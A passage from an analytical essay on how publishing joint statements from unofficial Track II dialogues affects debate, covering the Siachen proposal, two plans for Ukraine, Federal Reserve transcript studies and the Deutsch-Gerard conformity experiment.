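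This account comes from an opponent who had already used the word "treason", so its tone is unreliable. But Katoch had little reason to invent the denial, because it weakened his own case. The participants also wrote in the introduction to their final report that it would "summarise the main conclusions of the discussions", which supports Tyagi's description of the report.

Both men were partly right. The participants had no power to make an agreement between India and Pakistan, and they called neither of their texts one. But the proposal was more than "an account of the discussion", because it recommends a course of action and claims that the group reached consensus on it. Together with the list of names, this made it a joint statement by declared consensus, and the missing signatures made little practical difference.

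Critics could fault the Indian members however they described their relations with the government. Tyagi had written that no government agency had appointed them, a reply that Countercurrents, an Indian website, also quotes. This answered the suspicion of a secret official deal, but Katoch took it as an admission that private citizens had bargained over national territory. If Tyagi had said that the government approved of the talks, he would have confirmed that suspicion. The Indian members had asked the foreign ministry and the military for briefings, and afterwards sent their report to ministers, the national security adviser and the service chiefs. Critics could cite these contacts in support of either theory. One critic objected in the Indian Defence Review that the armed services do not normally brief private teams or accept their reports.

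The conveners' funding also raised suspicion. Katoch and Jain claimed that Pakistan's army or its intelligence service was behind the "Atlantic Council of Ottawa", a nonexistent body they had created by merging the two conveners into one. They offered no evidence, and the sponsors named in the release were American institutions. But Indian readers had a recent reason to believe the claim. In 2011 American prosecutors had charged Ghulam Nabi Fai with taking money from Pakistani intelligence. Fai ran a Kashmir lobby group in Washington and had entertained many Indian intellectuals. Vombatkere's suspicion that the talks served American policy at least fitted the list of sponsors, but he didn't show that any of them had influenced the plan.

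The critics also questioned the participants' competence and motives. SP's Land Forces, another military magazine, claimed that no Indian member had served at Siachen and that some could expect an ambassadorship or similar reward. Katoch later complained that a journalist in the group had responded by accusing the critics of being jealous of the foreign trips.

There is little sign of a comparable reaction in Pakistan, probably because Indian troops would have left the commanding heights, while Pakistani troops would have left much weaker positions below them. The joint text left the Indian participants far more open to criticism, even though it named both delegations equally.

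### Should Track II stay close to official policy?

The most useful criticism came from Premvir Das, a retired senior naval officer who had taken part in unofficial dialogues with several countries. In *Track II and Siachen*, he considered it improper for participants to take positions "substantially inconsistent with the views of their governments". In his view, they were there to explain their country's position, influence the other side and report back. He thought the Siachen plan did not meet this standard, but he did not call anyone a traitor.

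The group had adopted almost the opposite rule. Its members wrote in the final report that their job was not to "track Track 1" but to push ahead of it, by exploring ideas officials could not yet discuss. A dialogue that followed Das's rule would rarely produce anything the official negotiators had not already heard. By 2012 those negotiators had held more than a dozen rounds of talks on Siachen, so repeating the same ideas was unlikely to help.

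Das's argument is stronger when it comes to publication. A former air force chief who tries out an idea in a closed room poses little risk to his country. When he publishes it with Pakistani generals, people may give it extra weight because of the post he held. Katoch predicted that Pakistan would cite the text "for eternity" because so many former Indian officers had supported it. Kharab similarly argued that members who said they were only giving a personal opinion had credibility with the public because of their old ranks. The conveners had presumably chosen them for that credibility.

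### What the publicity did to the debate

The proposal stimulated discussion, as the participants had hoped. Besides the seminar on 15 October, there was a meeting at the India International Centre in Delhi, where two members defended the plan. According to Katoch in the Indian Defence Review, the audience there was hostile and included a former army chief.

Some of this discussion was about the plan itself, mainly what would happen if Pakistani or Chinese troops moved into the empty Indian posts. Critics said India could probably never retake them. The group had argued in its annex on monitoring that "nothing happens quickly on Siachen", so a secret return without an air supply route was unlikely, and that a few intruders could not survive there for long. Vombatkere found the right to punitive action strange, because it meant responding to a breach of the peace by starting to fight again.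 Noorani supported the plan, which he thought gave India the record of positions and Pakistan the withdrawal. He also thought the point about slow movement had been wrongly neglected.

Katoch claimed that Tyagi admitted privately that the group had not considered China's growing presence in the region. Katoch is the only source for this, but if his account is true, publication exposed a serious gap that a sympathetic group of experts had missed.

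The government distanced itself from the plan. On 10 November a reporter asked the defence minister, A. K. Antony, whether there were Track II efforts on Siachen. The Indian Defence Review quotes him as answering, "No, we are not for that", and saying that India's stand had not changed. The Lok Sabha's *Army Presence in Siachen* (2012) records him telling parliament in December that the area was "an integral part of India".

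The proposal would probably have met the same resistance in private, because it would have gone to the same ministers and service chiefs. The June talks had already failed. Katoch reports Tyagi as saying that the Indian military had told the group in its briefing that it did not want demilitarisation. ThePrint, an Indian news site, later credited the army's firm opposition with stopping such plans. The publicity may still have done some harm, because a minister who has rejected an idea in front of reporters will find it harder to return to it.

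The official talks seem to have stopped after June 2012. In the Lok Sabha's *Loss of Lives in Siachen* (2012), Antony called the May 2011 round the twelfth, which makes the June 2012 round the thirteenth. In 2016 a later defence minister, Manohar Parrikar, still counted 13, according to the newspaper DNA. He linked any solution to Pakistan's support for terrorism, a much larger dispute that a paper by retired officers could not have caused or settled.

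The effect on the people named lasted longer. The Hans India reported that in February 2016, more than three years after Lahore, the former army chief V. K. Singh was still criticising Shukla "and his friends" in Track II. He asked where they would put the new line of defence and claimed it would need almost 15 times as many troops. Shukla had argued against withdrawal before the proposal appeared. No available account mentions a prosecution.

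### Did the conveners take the paper down?

Some Indian critics wrote that the Atlantic Council had withdrawn the proposal from its website after the protests. Any such removal was temporary, since the proposal was on the site in 2025 and the press release was still there in 2026. The university has also kept its announcement online.

The critics may have seen a dead link. They cited the Council's old web address, and the Council has since moved its whole site to a new one. The Council could also have temporarily taken the paper down. It would have had a reason to, because its participants were under attack, but the broken link is the only evidence that it did.

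### The dialogue afterwards

The Lahore participants had asked the conveners to organise a second phase on terrorism, Sir Creek, crisis stability and the "trust deficit". Siachen was not on the list, presumably because they considered that work finished. No available account shows whether this group met again. The accusations may have ended it, or it may have continued without publicity.

Jones's wider programme, the Ottawa Dialogue, survived. The Takshashila Institution's *Anand Arni Participates in the Ottawa Dialogues in Bangkok* mentions meetings in September 2016, one of them for retired intelligence chiefs from the two countries. A University of Ottawa profile of Jones puts the number of participants across the Dialogue's projects at about 70. Other retired officials were still willing to take part after the 21 people were named in 2012.

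In the same profile, Jones describes a more discreet method: "We try to feed our ideas into the process quietly." He adds that the work depends on respecting confidentiality. The profile is undated but appears to be later than the Siachen affair. Jones may have held this view all along rather than learned it from the affair, since it is common among facilitators and he doesn't mention Siachen in the profile.

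His programme's record doesn't show a simple change from publicity to silence either. In June 2010, two years before Lahore, the Ottawa Dialogue adopted a statement in Copenhagen with five steps to make nuclear conflict less likely, according to Rediff's *india pak must restrict nuclear arms race*. In January 2015, the University of Ottawa announced another joint text, by retired intelligence officials, in *Experts call for cooperation between India and Pakistan to counter terrorism*.

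The 2015 announcement differs from the one in 2012. The experts "call for" cooperation, where in 2012 they "agree", so the headline presents the text as a recommendation. The release names no participants and lists only Jones, the convener, as a contact. The intelligence officials may have been more careful about publicity than soldiers and diplomats, but this time a journalist or general with questions would have had to write to Jones.

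## Two plans for Ukraine, 2014 and 2020: the party left out

In August 2014 American and Russian experts published a plan for ending the war in Ukraine. No Ukrainian had helped write it, whereas Indians had helped write the Siachen plan that other Indians criticized. Russia had annexed Crimea that March. Since April, fighting between Ukrainian forces and pro-Russian rebels in the Donbas (the eastern regions of Donetsk and Luhansk) had killed more than 2,000 people. In 2020 a much larger group published a statement about the same war. Three Ukrainians signed it, but Ukraine's president still complained that foreigners were trying to settle the matter behind his country's back.

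### Thirteen people on a Finnish island

Six Americans and seven Russians met in late June 2014 on Boisto, an island off the southern coast of Finland. *Here's One American-Russian 24-Point Plan to Solve Ukraine* (Friedman, 2014) printed their text and names. The American co-chairs, Thomas Graham and Andrew Weiss, had both worked on Russia for the National Security Council. The Russian co-chair, Alexander Dynkin, directed IMEMO, a research institute in Moscow, and another member of his delegation had run Russia's foreign intelligence service. The Finnish foreign ministry, IMEMO and an American foundation, the Carnegie Corporation of New York, sponsored the meeting. Five of the thirteen participants held posts at IMEMO or the Carnegie Corporation, so sponsors were among the authors, as at IDAIS.

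Menon (2014), one of the Americans, writes in *The War Over the "Boisto" Ukraine Peace Proposal* that draft proposals emerged from the meeting, that the participants discussed them further in "extensive email exchanges", and that all of them agreed to the result. He doesn't name a drafter. The exchanges took up to two months, long enough to ask a Ukrainian for comments, but Menon doesn't mention anyone doing so.

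Ukraine's official position was easy to find. *Poroshenko Outlines Peace Plan for Donetsk and Luhansk* reports that President Petro Poroshenko explained his own peace plan on television on 21 June. Finland, whose foreign ministry had helped pay for Boisto, endorsed Poroshenko's plan on 2 July, according to the Finnish Government's *President of the Republic and the Cabinet Committee on Foreign and Security* (2014).

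The Atlantic and the Russian newspaper Kommersant published the Boisto text on 26 August, the day Poroshenko met Vladimir Putin in Minsk. The Finnish foreign ministry confirmed the June meeting that day, and AP's *Secret US-Russia talks on Ukraine held in Finland* (2014) made it sound like official diplomacy. The word "secret" may have been the agency's own. In the tweet quoted in Business Standard's *US, Russia held secret Ukraine meeting*, the ministry says only that it helped at the request of the American and Russian "parties", though that word also suggests governments. A day later the Russian foreign ministry corrected the impression, calling the meeting a contact between non-government and academic circles, according to Xinhua's *Russia denies secret negotiation with US over Ukraine* (2014).

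### Twenty-four points

The group called its list the "Boisto agenda" and described it as "a set of issues for a high-level U.S.-Russian dialogue". It added that this dialogue should be part of a larger discussion that "must include Ukrainian as well as European ...". Kommersant's English title, *Toward a diplomatic resolution of the Ukraine crisis*, is almost as cautious. The Atlantic billed the list in its headline as a 24-step plan to resolve the crisis, and the critics attacked it under that name.

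In the editor's introduction, Friedman had written that Kyiv accused Moscow of waging war and Moscow accused Kyiv of violently repressing Russian-speakers. KHPG's *Russian ’Resolution’ of a Russian-manufactured Crisis*, a commentary from a human rights group in Kharkiv, mistakenly attributes this sentence to the Boisto group and criticises its false balance.

Some of the points, such as a ceasefire with international monitors and help for refugees, would have been hard for anyone to reject. Others would have required much more of Ukraine, which was to withdraw its army from the conflict zones and its National Guard from Donetsk and Luhansk, its own territory. Russia would pull regular units back from the same zones, and there would be limits on troops near the border.

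The section on Crimea is the most lopsided. It provides for a "guarantee" of uninterrupted water and energy, most of which came from mainland Ukraine, but only for "discussion" of two issues Ukraine cared about, the peninsula's legal status and Ukrainian companies' access to offshore oil and gas. A Ukrainian participant would probably have noticed this in the first draft. At Camp David, too, what the mediator could get everyone to accept had depended partly on who was invited.

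### The open letter and Menon's reply

Six days later The Atlantic published an open letter coordinated by David Kramer, the president of Freedom House, an American organisation that promotes democracy. *Against the 24-Step Plan for Peace in Ukraine* (Friedman 2014) gives the full text. The signers wrote that the exclusion of Ukrainians "disqualifies this initiative from any serious consideration". They also objected that the group had treated the invader and the invaded as equals, interfered in Ukraine's domestic affairs, apparently accepted the loss of Crimea, and wanted permanent guarantees that Ukraine would stay outside military alliances.

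The last objection misreads the text. The group had written of "mutual respect for the non-bloc status of Ukraine as stipulated by Ukrainian legislation", and Ukraine could change that legislation. Menon explains that the American participants disagreed about whether Ukraine should join NATO, so they could never have agreed on wording that settled the question. He admits the compromise was "ungainly". Two New York Times reporters also took the wording to mean that Ukraine would renounce NATO, which Menon found understandable.

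The critics disagreed with one another about Crimea. PONARS Eurasia's *What's Wrong with the Boisto Plan*, published on the day of the Minsk meeting, praised the group for keeping Crimea on the agenda at all. Its main complaint was that the plan would freeze the conflict instead of resolving it.

Menon answered the charge of moral equivalence by saying that nobody solves a hard problem by first demanding a confession from the other side. Poroshenko seems to have agreed, since his own plan avoided the question of Russia's responsibility. But a president who does not assign blame can hope for something in return and can raise the matter again later, whereas Ukraine gets nothing when thirteen foreigners leave the question out.

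Menon also wrote, wrongly, that the vast majority of the critics were Americans and few were Ukrainians. Only about half of the nearly 90 signers were American, and about 20 were Ukrainian, including two members of parliament and a former ambassador to Washington. It is unknown how much of the letter the Ukrainians wrote.

One of them, Oleksandr Sushko, worked at a research institute in Kyiv. In *After the Ukraine-Russia War*, Sushko (2014) argues that attempts to find quick common ground "only provoke further scandal". He also says that Ukraine, if desperate, should accept a frozen conflict in parts of the Donbas rather than give the rebels a veto over the whole country. The letter he had signed called another frozen conflict unacceptable. He may have changed his mind, or he may have thought that Kyiv should decide whether to make such a concession.

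### The Twelve Steps

The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group (EASLG) is an informal network of former and current officials and experts. Its four sponsors in 2020 were the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit; the European Leadership Network in London; the Munich Security Conference; and the Russian International Affairs Council in Moscow. None was Ukrainian. EASLG's *Twelve Steps Toward Greater Security in Ukraine and the Euro-Atlantic Region* (2020) names five co-conveners, including Wolfgang Ischinger, who chaired the Munich conference, and Igor Ivanov, a former Russian foreign minister.

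The list that EASLG published on the European Leadership Network's website has 46 signatories from 13 countries. Four are Russians, all from the Russian co-sponsor. The three Ukrainians are Oleksandr Chalyi and Vasyl Filipchuk, both former diplomats, and Oleksiy Semeniy, who had advised the secretary of Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council until the previous month. A version updated on 19 February omits Erich Vad, a retired German general, leaving 45 names. He may have withdrawn after the uproar or been listed by mistake.

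NTI's *Fact Sheet on "Twelve Steps Toward Greater Security in Ukraine"* says that "more than 25" participants, including outside experts, worked on the statement for six months. So perhaps 20 of the signatories only endorsed it. The fact sheet doesn't say who wrote the text, but parts of it look like the work of specialists. The passage on clearing landmines includes a request for permission to use high explosives, which a retired foreign minister is unlikely to have thought of. The head of the HALO Trust, a charity that clears mines, was a signatory. So was the director-general of the International Commission on Missing Persons, which the group suggested could help to trace the missing. Someone at one of the sponsors probably put the contributions together. Nine of the signatories held posts at NTI, which has long worked on securing radioactive materials, the subject of the ninth step.

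The conveners may also have influenced the political recommendations. The group proposed a new dialogue on European security for which the EASLG "can provide a foundation", and suggested starting work on sanctions in Track II.

Most of the statement concerns practical measures such as safer crossing points and a restored military liaison centre. The controversy was mainly over the eighth and twelfth steps and the first sentence, which refers to "the conflict in and around Ukraine" without naming an aggressor. Under the eighth step, specific actions to implement the Minsk agreements, the ceasefire deals of 2014 and 2015, would lead to corresponding changes in sanctions. This assumes a shared understanding of what counts as implementation. *The Minsk Conundrum* (Allan, 2020), a Chatham House paper, argues that there was none, because Ukraine saw the agreements as a way to recover its sovereignty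 while Russia saw them as a way to limit it. The twelfth step is a national dialogue about Ukrainian identity that would engage with "perspectives" from neighbours, especially Poland, Hungary and Russia.

### Off the conference website and back

The statement appeared on the Munich conference's website on 14 February 2020, the conference's first day, next to its official report. Matsuka, a journalist from the Donbas, writes in the opinion piece *The 12-Step Plan* that the first newspaper to publish it was Kommersant, that morning. Kommersant had also printed the Boisto text. The headline of *Munich conference*, an article by Ukraine's state news agency, Ukrinform, attributed the group's opening claim to the conference.

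The text disappeared from the website later that day. UNIAN's *Controversial Munich plan for Donbas taken off Security Conference site*, which relies on another Ukrainian outlet, European Pravda, reports that the site had also deleted a note calling the conference a co-author. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Peace plan on Ukraine deleted from Munich Conference website*, the agency's correspondent also found the text missing. In UNIAN's *MFA Ukraine comments on "Munich plan" for Donbas settlement*, a spokeswoman for Ukraine's foreign ministry confirms the removal and says the conference's leaders did not regard the text as an official document. The evidence for this removal is much stronger than the evidence that the Siachen proposal was removed.

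Matsuka reports that the text reappeared on the evening of 15 February. The Munich Security Conference's *Controversial debate about proposals towards advancing the solution of the Ukraine crisis* confirms that it reappeared, but not when. That page links to the statement and to criticism from the Atlantic Council and from five Ukrainian alumni of a conference programme for young leaders, but it does not mention the removal. Matsuka quotes the explanation that there had been "a large number of inquiries", which could mean web traffic or complaints.

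Removing the statement did not calm its critics. On 17 February a Ukrainian movement against "capitulation" issued a protest signed by more than 80 people, most of them diplomats, scholars and activists. The Atlantic Council's *How Kyiv views the 12 step plan* (2020) reprints it. The signers called the removal a "telling development" that showed the statement was "fatally flawed", although the statement had been back online for two days. The conference would have done better to leave it online and add the criticism and a disclaimer beside it.

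### Critics and defenders in 2020

Twenty-nine Western experts and former officials replied on the day the statement came out, in the Atlantic Council's *Flawed peace plan for Ukraine doesn’t pass muster* (2020). Nine of them, including Kramer, had also signed the letter against Boisto. The group called most of the steps constructive but the description of the war "Kremlin-friendly", and suggested that this wording had perhaps been needed to get Russians to sign. They argued that easing sanctions in return for partial implementation of the Minsk agreements would undercut the European Union's position that Russia had to carry them out in full. They also called the identity dialogue a "dubious meddle in Ukraine's internal affairs".

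NTI replied that the statement was a "menu" of options and had never been a peace plan. The text partly supports this, since it contains no sequence of steps and no final settlement. NTI also quoted the critics' remark that most of the steps were constructive, but left out their next sentence, in which they called several "problematic".

Ischinger's defence was weaker. In UNIAN's *Don't take it so seriously*, he says he signed "privately", as Carl Bildt had, and that people should not take such proposals "so terribly seriously". But the statement lists him as a co-convener under his conference title and names the conference as a sponsor. Bildt, a former Swedish prime minister, is on neither version of the list. The quotation comes from a report in Ukrainian, so it may be mistranslated.

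Having three Ukrainian signatories did little to protect the text from Ukrainian criticism. Matsuka says they helped prepare it, but it is unclear whether they got anything changed. The foreign ministry said the contents did not match Ukraine's position. President Volodymyr Zelensky told the conference that Ukrainians were the ones living through the war, and added, "I just want to remind you that you can ask us." He evidently meant his government, and none of the three signatories spoke for it or for the many Ukrainians who considered the steps a surrender.

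### Does publication weaken the absent party?

Nobody set out the critics' case in full, but their objections fit together into an argument:

1. When experts from two rival sides agree on a text, readers take its terms to be reasonable.
2. The absent party must then argue against something that looks like a consensus.
3. Publication therefore changes the bargaining, even if no government adopts the text.

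Suppose possible settlements run from 0, which Ukraine wants, to 10, which Russia wants. If American experts would accept 4 and Russian experts hold out for 10, they might meet at 7. That is halfway between the two groups of experts, but the midpoint between Ukraine and Russia is 5. Readers therefore can't tell from the experts' agreement whether the terms are fair to a party that wasn't in the room.

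The texts misled fewer readers than this suggests. Informed readers noticed who was missing, although Friedman wrote that the Boisto ideas "chart a path to peace". The critics in 2020 thought the Russian signatures probably explained the bad wording. Much of the Twelve Steps' apparent authority came from its publication on the conference's website, and the organisers could have kept the two separate.

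Arguing back was a real but uneven burden. Ukraine's foreign ministry dismissed the Twelve Steps in a few sentences as a private initiative. Zelensky answered them in a discussion that CNN carried live, so the plan also gave him an opportunity. It probably hurt him more at home. In the Kyiv Post's *Proposed peace plan for Donbas faces criticism for ‘Kremlin-friendly’ terms*, Poroshenko, by then in opposition, calls the plan a capitulation and claims that it would let Russia decide how Ukrainians identify themselves, a claim that goes well beyond the plan's text. Matsuka writes that Poroshenko's team used the affair to argue that only their party could defend Ukraine.

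In 2014 the Ukrainian critics also had to reach The Atlantic's readers, and did so in a letter that an American organised. People without such contacts might not have reached those readers.

There is little evidence that either text changed the official negotiations. The Daily Beast's *How a U.S. Think Tank Fell for Putin* (2015), whose writer had signed the letter against Boisto, says that America and its European partners ignored the plan while Russia's foreign ministry "seized on it". The Russian statement it quotes welcomes the experts' intentions and blames Kyiv for the bloodshed, but endorses none of the 24 points. By early September 2014, Russian and Ukrainian officials were discussing a ceasefire and monitoring. Menon himself writes that this was "not because of Boisto" but because any peace would need them.

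A small effect would be hard to detect, since negotiators seldom record what shifted their expectations. The critics in 2020 feared that the statement would make it easier for Western politicians to weaken sanctions, but they gave no example of a politician who cited it. The statement could also have had the opposite effect, because an official in Kyiv who privately saw some use in a sanctions roadmap would have had good reason to keep quiet after the word "capitulation" was repeated across Ukrainian television.

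### The right to publish

Menon's more basic reply was that private experts may discuss any country they like. Governments routinely talk about countries that are not present. Alexander Motyl, an American scholar who had signed the letter, had just published an article urging Ukraine to give up the Donbas, and nobody said he had no right to. Menon could also have cited John Herbst and Richard Kauzlarich, former American ambassadors who had signed too. Days before the Boisto text appeared, they and five others had published their own proposals in *A Diplomatic Solution for Ukraine* (Bond, Corboy and colleagues 2014), apparently without a Ukrainian co-author.

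This is a good answer to anyone who thinks outsiders should keep silent. It also shows that the critics' rule about Ukrainian participation was too broad, because they didn't apply it to themselves. But Motyl's article carried only his own authority, whereas the Boisto group presented its list as something both Americans and Russians could accept. That made the plan newsworthy, but it also made the absence of Ukrainians matter more. Menon also says the group had no illusions about its influence, yet it published to shape the debate. The group can't expect readers to take its proposals seriously and also use its lack of influence as a defence.

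In *A Ten Point Plan for Ukraine*, a separate proposal under his own name, Menon wanted the official negotiators to work under a media blackout. He evidently saw that publicity could hurt a negotiation, but he thought experts without official standing were in a different position.

The three Ukrainians who signed in 2020 found it hardest to use the right that Menon defended. UNIAN described them as known for cooperating with Russia. Myrotvorets, a Ukrainian website, posted some of their personal information, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why we welcome debate on Ukraine*. The Council's Eurasia Center, which had published the critics' statement, called the attempts to intimidate the Ukrainians "wrong" and said they "must stop". Ischinger, by contrast, told a reporter not to take the matter so seriously and went on running his conference. The EASLG also kept publishing, and released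 *Shrinking the Zone of Confrontation and Competition* in February 2024, two years into Russia's full-scale invasion.

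## What publicity does to expert discussion: the Federal Reserve after 1993

Critics' attacks on the Siachen and Ukraine plans came after publication, so they don't show whether the prospect of publication had changed what participants said. Researchers would need a record of the discussions to find out, and unofficial dialogues rarely keep one that outsiders can read. The best substitute is the transcripts of the interest-rate committee at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Staff transcribed its meetings almost word for word, both in years when members thought their remarks were private and in years when they knew the public would read them.

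### How the members found out

The Federal Open Market Committee has 19 members: seven governors in Washington and the presidents of 12 regional banks. All of them join the discussion, but only 12 can vote at a time. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) describes how the members learned that their meetings had been transcribed. Since the 1970s staff had taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and the members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. The staff did record over them, but kept typed transcripts. Most members discovered this in October 1993, while Congressman Henry B. Gonzalez was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open. The committee soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and in February 1995 it formally extended the policy to future meetings.

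Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had told Congress that publication would discourage members from trying out half-formed ideas. He feared the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

The change surprised most members and had nothing to do with how their discussions were going. Comparing the earlier and later meetings is therefore more informative than most before-and-after comparisons, although the economy and the membership also changed in those years.

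### Less disagreement out loud

*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage 2008) models experts who care about their careers and compares their incentives to dissent in public and in private. Meade and Stasavage tested the model on 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997, using Meade's record of whether each member agreed with Greenspan's proposals. Members voiced less disagreement after 1993. The working paper of the same title (Meade and Stasavage 2004) reports this decline both for interest rates and for the "bias", the committee's leaning about its next move.

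*How committees of experts interact with the outside world* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2007) gives counts from the same data for the voting members. It leaves out 1993 because it is hard to tell at which meeting the members knew that their words would become public.

| Voting members | 1989–92 (32 meetings) | 1994–97 (32 meetings) |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions on Greenspan's rate proposal | 325 | 320 |
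| Disagreed aloud | 48 | 27 |
| Governors who disagreed aloud | 17 | 5 |
| Regional presidents who disagreed aloud | 31 | 22 |
| Disagreed aloud but voted for the proposal | 27 | 16 |
| Formal dissenting votes | 35 | 13 |

Voiced disagreement fell from about 15 percent of opinions to about 8 percent. If each opinion were independent, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in a hundred times. But the same people spoke at meeting after meeting, so the evidence is weaker than that.

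Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, originally reported much higher figures, with 28 percent of voters and 34 percent of non-voters disagreeing with Greenspan on the rate. She later corrected these to 11.8 and 19.3 percent, and the figure for voters fits the counts above. The non-voters may have spoken more freely because they did not have to put their names to the decision. But the gap is weak evidence for this, because all the governors vote and they disagreed with Greenspan less often than the presidents did.

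Swank and colleagues explain why experts might want to hide disagreement. Suppose competent committee members always judge the economy correctly, while incompetent ones choose between two policies at random. Two competent members will always agree, so if two members disagree, outsiders know that at least one is guessing. If outsiders initially think each member has a 50 percent chance of being competent, agreement raises that figure to 60 percent and disagreement lowers it to 33 percent. Both members therefore look more competent when they agree, even if both are wrong. Scientists who issue a joint statement on nuclear weapons or AI have the same reason to leave out their reservations.

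The model also predicts that members will move their real argument to unrecorded conversations. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, recalled that Greenspan used to visit the governors before a meeting to explain where he was leaning, and later did this at the governors' own session the day before. Meyer found that session much livelier than the official meeting. The regional presidents took no part in these talks. Voiced disagreement fell by 71 percent among the governors but by only 29 percent among the presidents, which is what one would expect if the governors had already argued in private.

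But Meyer joined the committee about three years after the change, so he had not seen how common such talks were before it. President Clinton also appointed new governors in this period, and they may have agreed with Greenspan more often than their predecessors had.

### Better prepared but more cautious newcomers

Hansen and colleagues tried to separate the effect of publicity from other changes in the 1990s by comparing members who were new to the Federal Reserve with veterans. They reasoned that newcomers had more to prove, because outsiders knew less about them, and so should have reacted more strongly to publicity if members were worried about their reputations. A recession or a new fashion in economics that affected everyone equally would not change the difference between the two groups.

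They studied the 19 people who were on the committee at the time of the discovery, covering roughly four years before it and four years after. They also analyzed two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members described the state of the economy, mostly from material they had prepared. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded.

In the policy discussion, members on average used 30 percent more words after the change but made 16 percent fewer separate statements and asked 29 percent fewer questions. They seem to have begun reading out speeches. Colleagues also told Meyer that the presentations used to be more spontaneous. Part of the drop in statements may be an artefact, because staff lightly edited the transcripts after 1993 and could have removed short interjections.

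The newcomers began quoting many more numbers and covering more topics when they described the economy, but they spoke less and kept to fewer topics when they discussed policy. A newcomer cut back more than a colleague with 20 more years of experience, by an extra 34 percent of the committee's earlier average for statements and an extra 52 percent for questions.

Hansen and colleagues measured conformity with software that sorts words into topics by how often they occur together. They identified the topics that members tended to raise when Meade had recorded them as disagreeing with Greenspan, and estimated from each member's remarks how likely that person was to agree. After the discovery, the newcomers became about 3.5 percent more likely to agree, relative to the veterans. Hansen and colleagues found no such pattern when they repeated the analysis as if the discovery had happened in October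 1990.

The effect is small, and they found no significant change in the estimated chance of agreement for the committee as a whole. The difference between newcomers and veterans was also no longer significant when they used Meade's record of disagreement instead of their estimate. Their study therefore supports the idea that publicity makes people with more at stake more cautious, but it doesn't independently confirm the general fall in disagreement that Meade and Stasavage found.

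The evidence of better preparation also has a weakness, because a member can quote figures just to look well prepared. But the topics newcomers raised became better predictors of what their colleagues, especially Greenspan, would talk about at the next meeting. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity. However, they measured which topics came up, and a member can take up a colleague's topic without accepting the colleague's view.

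Later work is also divided on whether publicity did harm. Hansen and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Fehrler and Hughes, *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, as evidence of conformity. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) estimated how often committee members recommended the right policy between 1970 and 2008 in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*. They agree that publicity reduced dissent on average, but estimate that it improved recommendations overall because members suppressed their policy biases to look competent and unbiased. They also find that conformity rose among the governors and fell among the presidents. These results depend on a model that assumes each meeting has one correct policy, which is more plausible for interest rates than for the borders of a Palestinian state.

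### Writing a judgement down

The usual worry about publicity in Track II is that participants will refuse to move from their positions, but the members of the Federal Reserve's committee became more agreeable. An experiment from 1955 helps explain how both can happen. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard asked 101 students which of three lines was as long as a given line. The answer was easy to see, but each student first learned the answers of three other people, who all gave the same wrong answer on 24 of 36 occasions. These people were the experimenters' accomplices or, when partitions separated the students, their answers were simulated by lights on a panel.

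Some students wrote down their own judgement before they learned what the others thought. The table gives the average number of times a student went along with the wrong answer.

| What the student did first | Behind partitions | Face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote nothing | 5.92 | 7.08 |
| Wrote on a pad and erased each judgement after answering | 3.90 | Not tried |
| Wrote on an unsigned sheet and later threw it away | 1.37 | 1.67 |
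| Wrote on a signed sheet for the experimenter | 1.38 | 2.52 |

Writing a judgement on paper made students much less likely to give in, but signing the paper had no further effect. Students who signed did give in less often than those who wrote on an erasable pad. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students with an unsigned sheet still felt that others could see what they had written. This is plausible, but they came up with the explanation after seeing the results. Even the signed sheet was public only in the sense that one experimenter would read it, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of signing a text that newspapers will print.

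Another version of the experiment is closer to the last day of a workshop. Deutsch and Gerard told some students that they belonged to a group, and offered theatre tickets to the five groups that made the fewest mistakes. These students sat behind partitions and wrote nothing down. They gave in 12.47 times on average, about twice as often as students without a group, although this made their own group less likely to win. Seven of the 15 said afterwards, without being asked, that they had felt an obligation to the others. Experts who must finish a joint text before they fly home also share a task, and may accept a sentence they think is wrong out of the same sense of obligation.

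Researchers have often repeated the psychologist Solomon Asch's basic line experiment. According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Effects of Others’ Examples and Opinions*, people still conform a good deal wherever it takes place, though somewhat less in North America than in the 1950s. These repetitions support the finding that people give in to a group, which is separate from the finding that writing a judgement down protects them.

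### Steadying an agreement or freezing a disagreement

The students committed themselves before they heard from the others. An expert who publishes an article about a conflict before attending a workshop on it does something similar, while one who signs a joint statement at the end commits after hearing the other side. Commitment could make the first expert hold to the published view and the second hold to the joint statement.

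Suppose a participant loses 5 points of credibility if she goes back on anything she has published. If she has published a hard line, she will turn down a compromise worth 3 points to her, even though she would have accepted it in private, so publicity can freeze a disagreement. But if she has already signed the compromise, the same loss keeps the agreement stable, because critics at home who could reward her with 3 points for disowning it will fail too.

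A text that prints both sides' positions can have both effects at once. The Israeli and Palestinian members of the Joint Working Group endorsed a Palestinian state together but stated separate positions on its borders. Signing probably made it harder for any of them to abandon the two-state solution or to give way on the borders. This is a good argument for the kind of talks Kelman had earlier preferred, in which nobody could hold participants to what they said.

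Resisting the group was good in the experiment because the students' own judgements were usually right. Commitment would have protected a mistaken judgement just as well, and nobody can check who is right in a political dispute by measuring, as they could with the lines in the experiment.

Not every signed text binds people tightly, either. The London statement of 2026 left out three of the five red lines from Beijing without explaining why, and this caused the organisers no apparent difficulty. Dropping a demand quietly is probably easier than contradicting it, especially when no adversary at the meeting is asking for the change.

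### Applying this to adversaries

A joint statement doesn't show who argued for what, unlike the published transcripts, which attribute every remark to a named person. The Chatham House Rule keeps even the list of speakers confidential. A workshop that ends with a short public text is therefore more like the Federal Reserve before 1993, when the committee already published its decisions and votes but its members thought their discussions would stay private.

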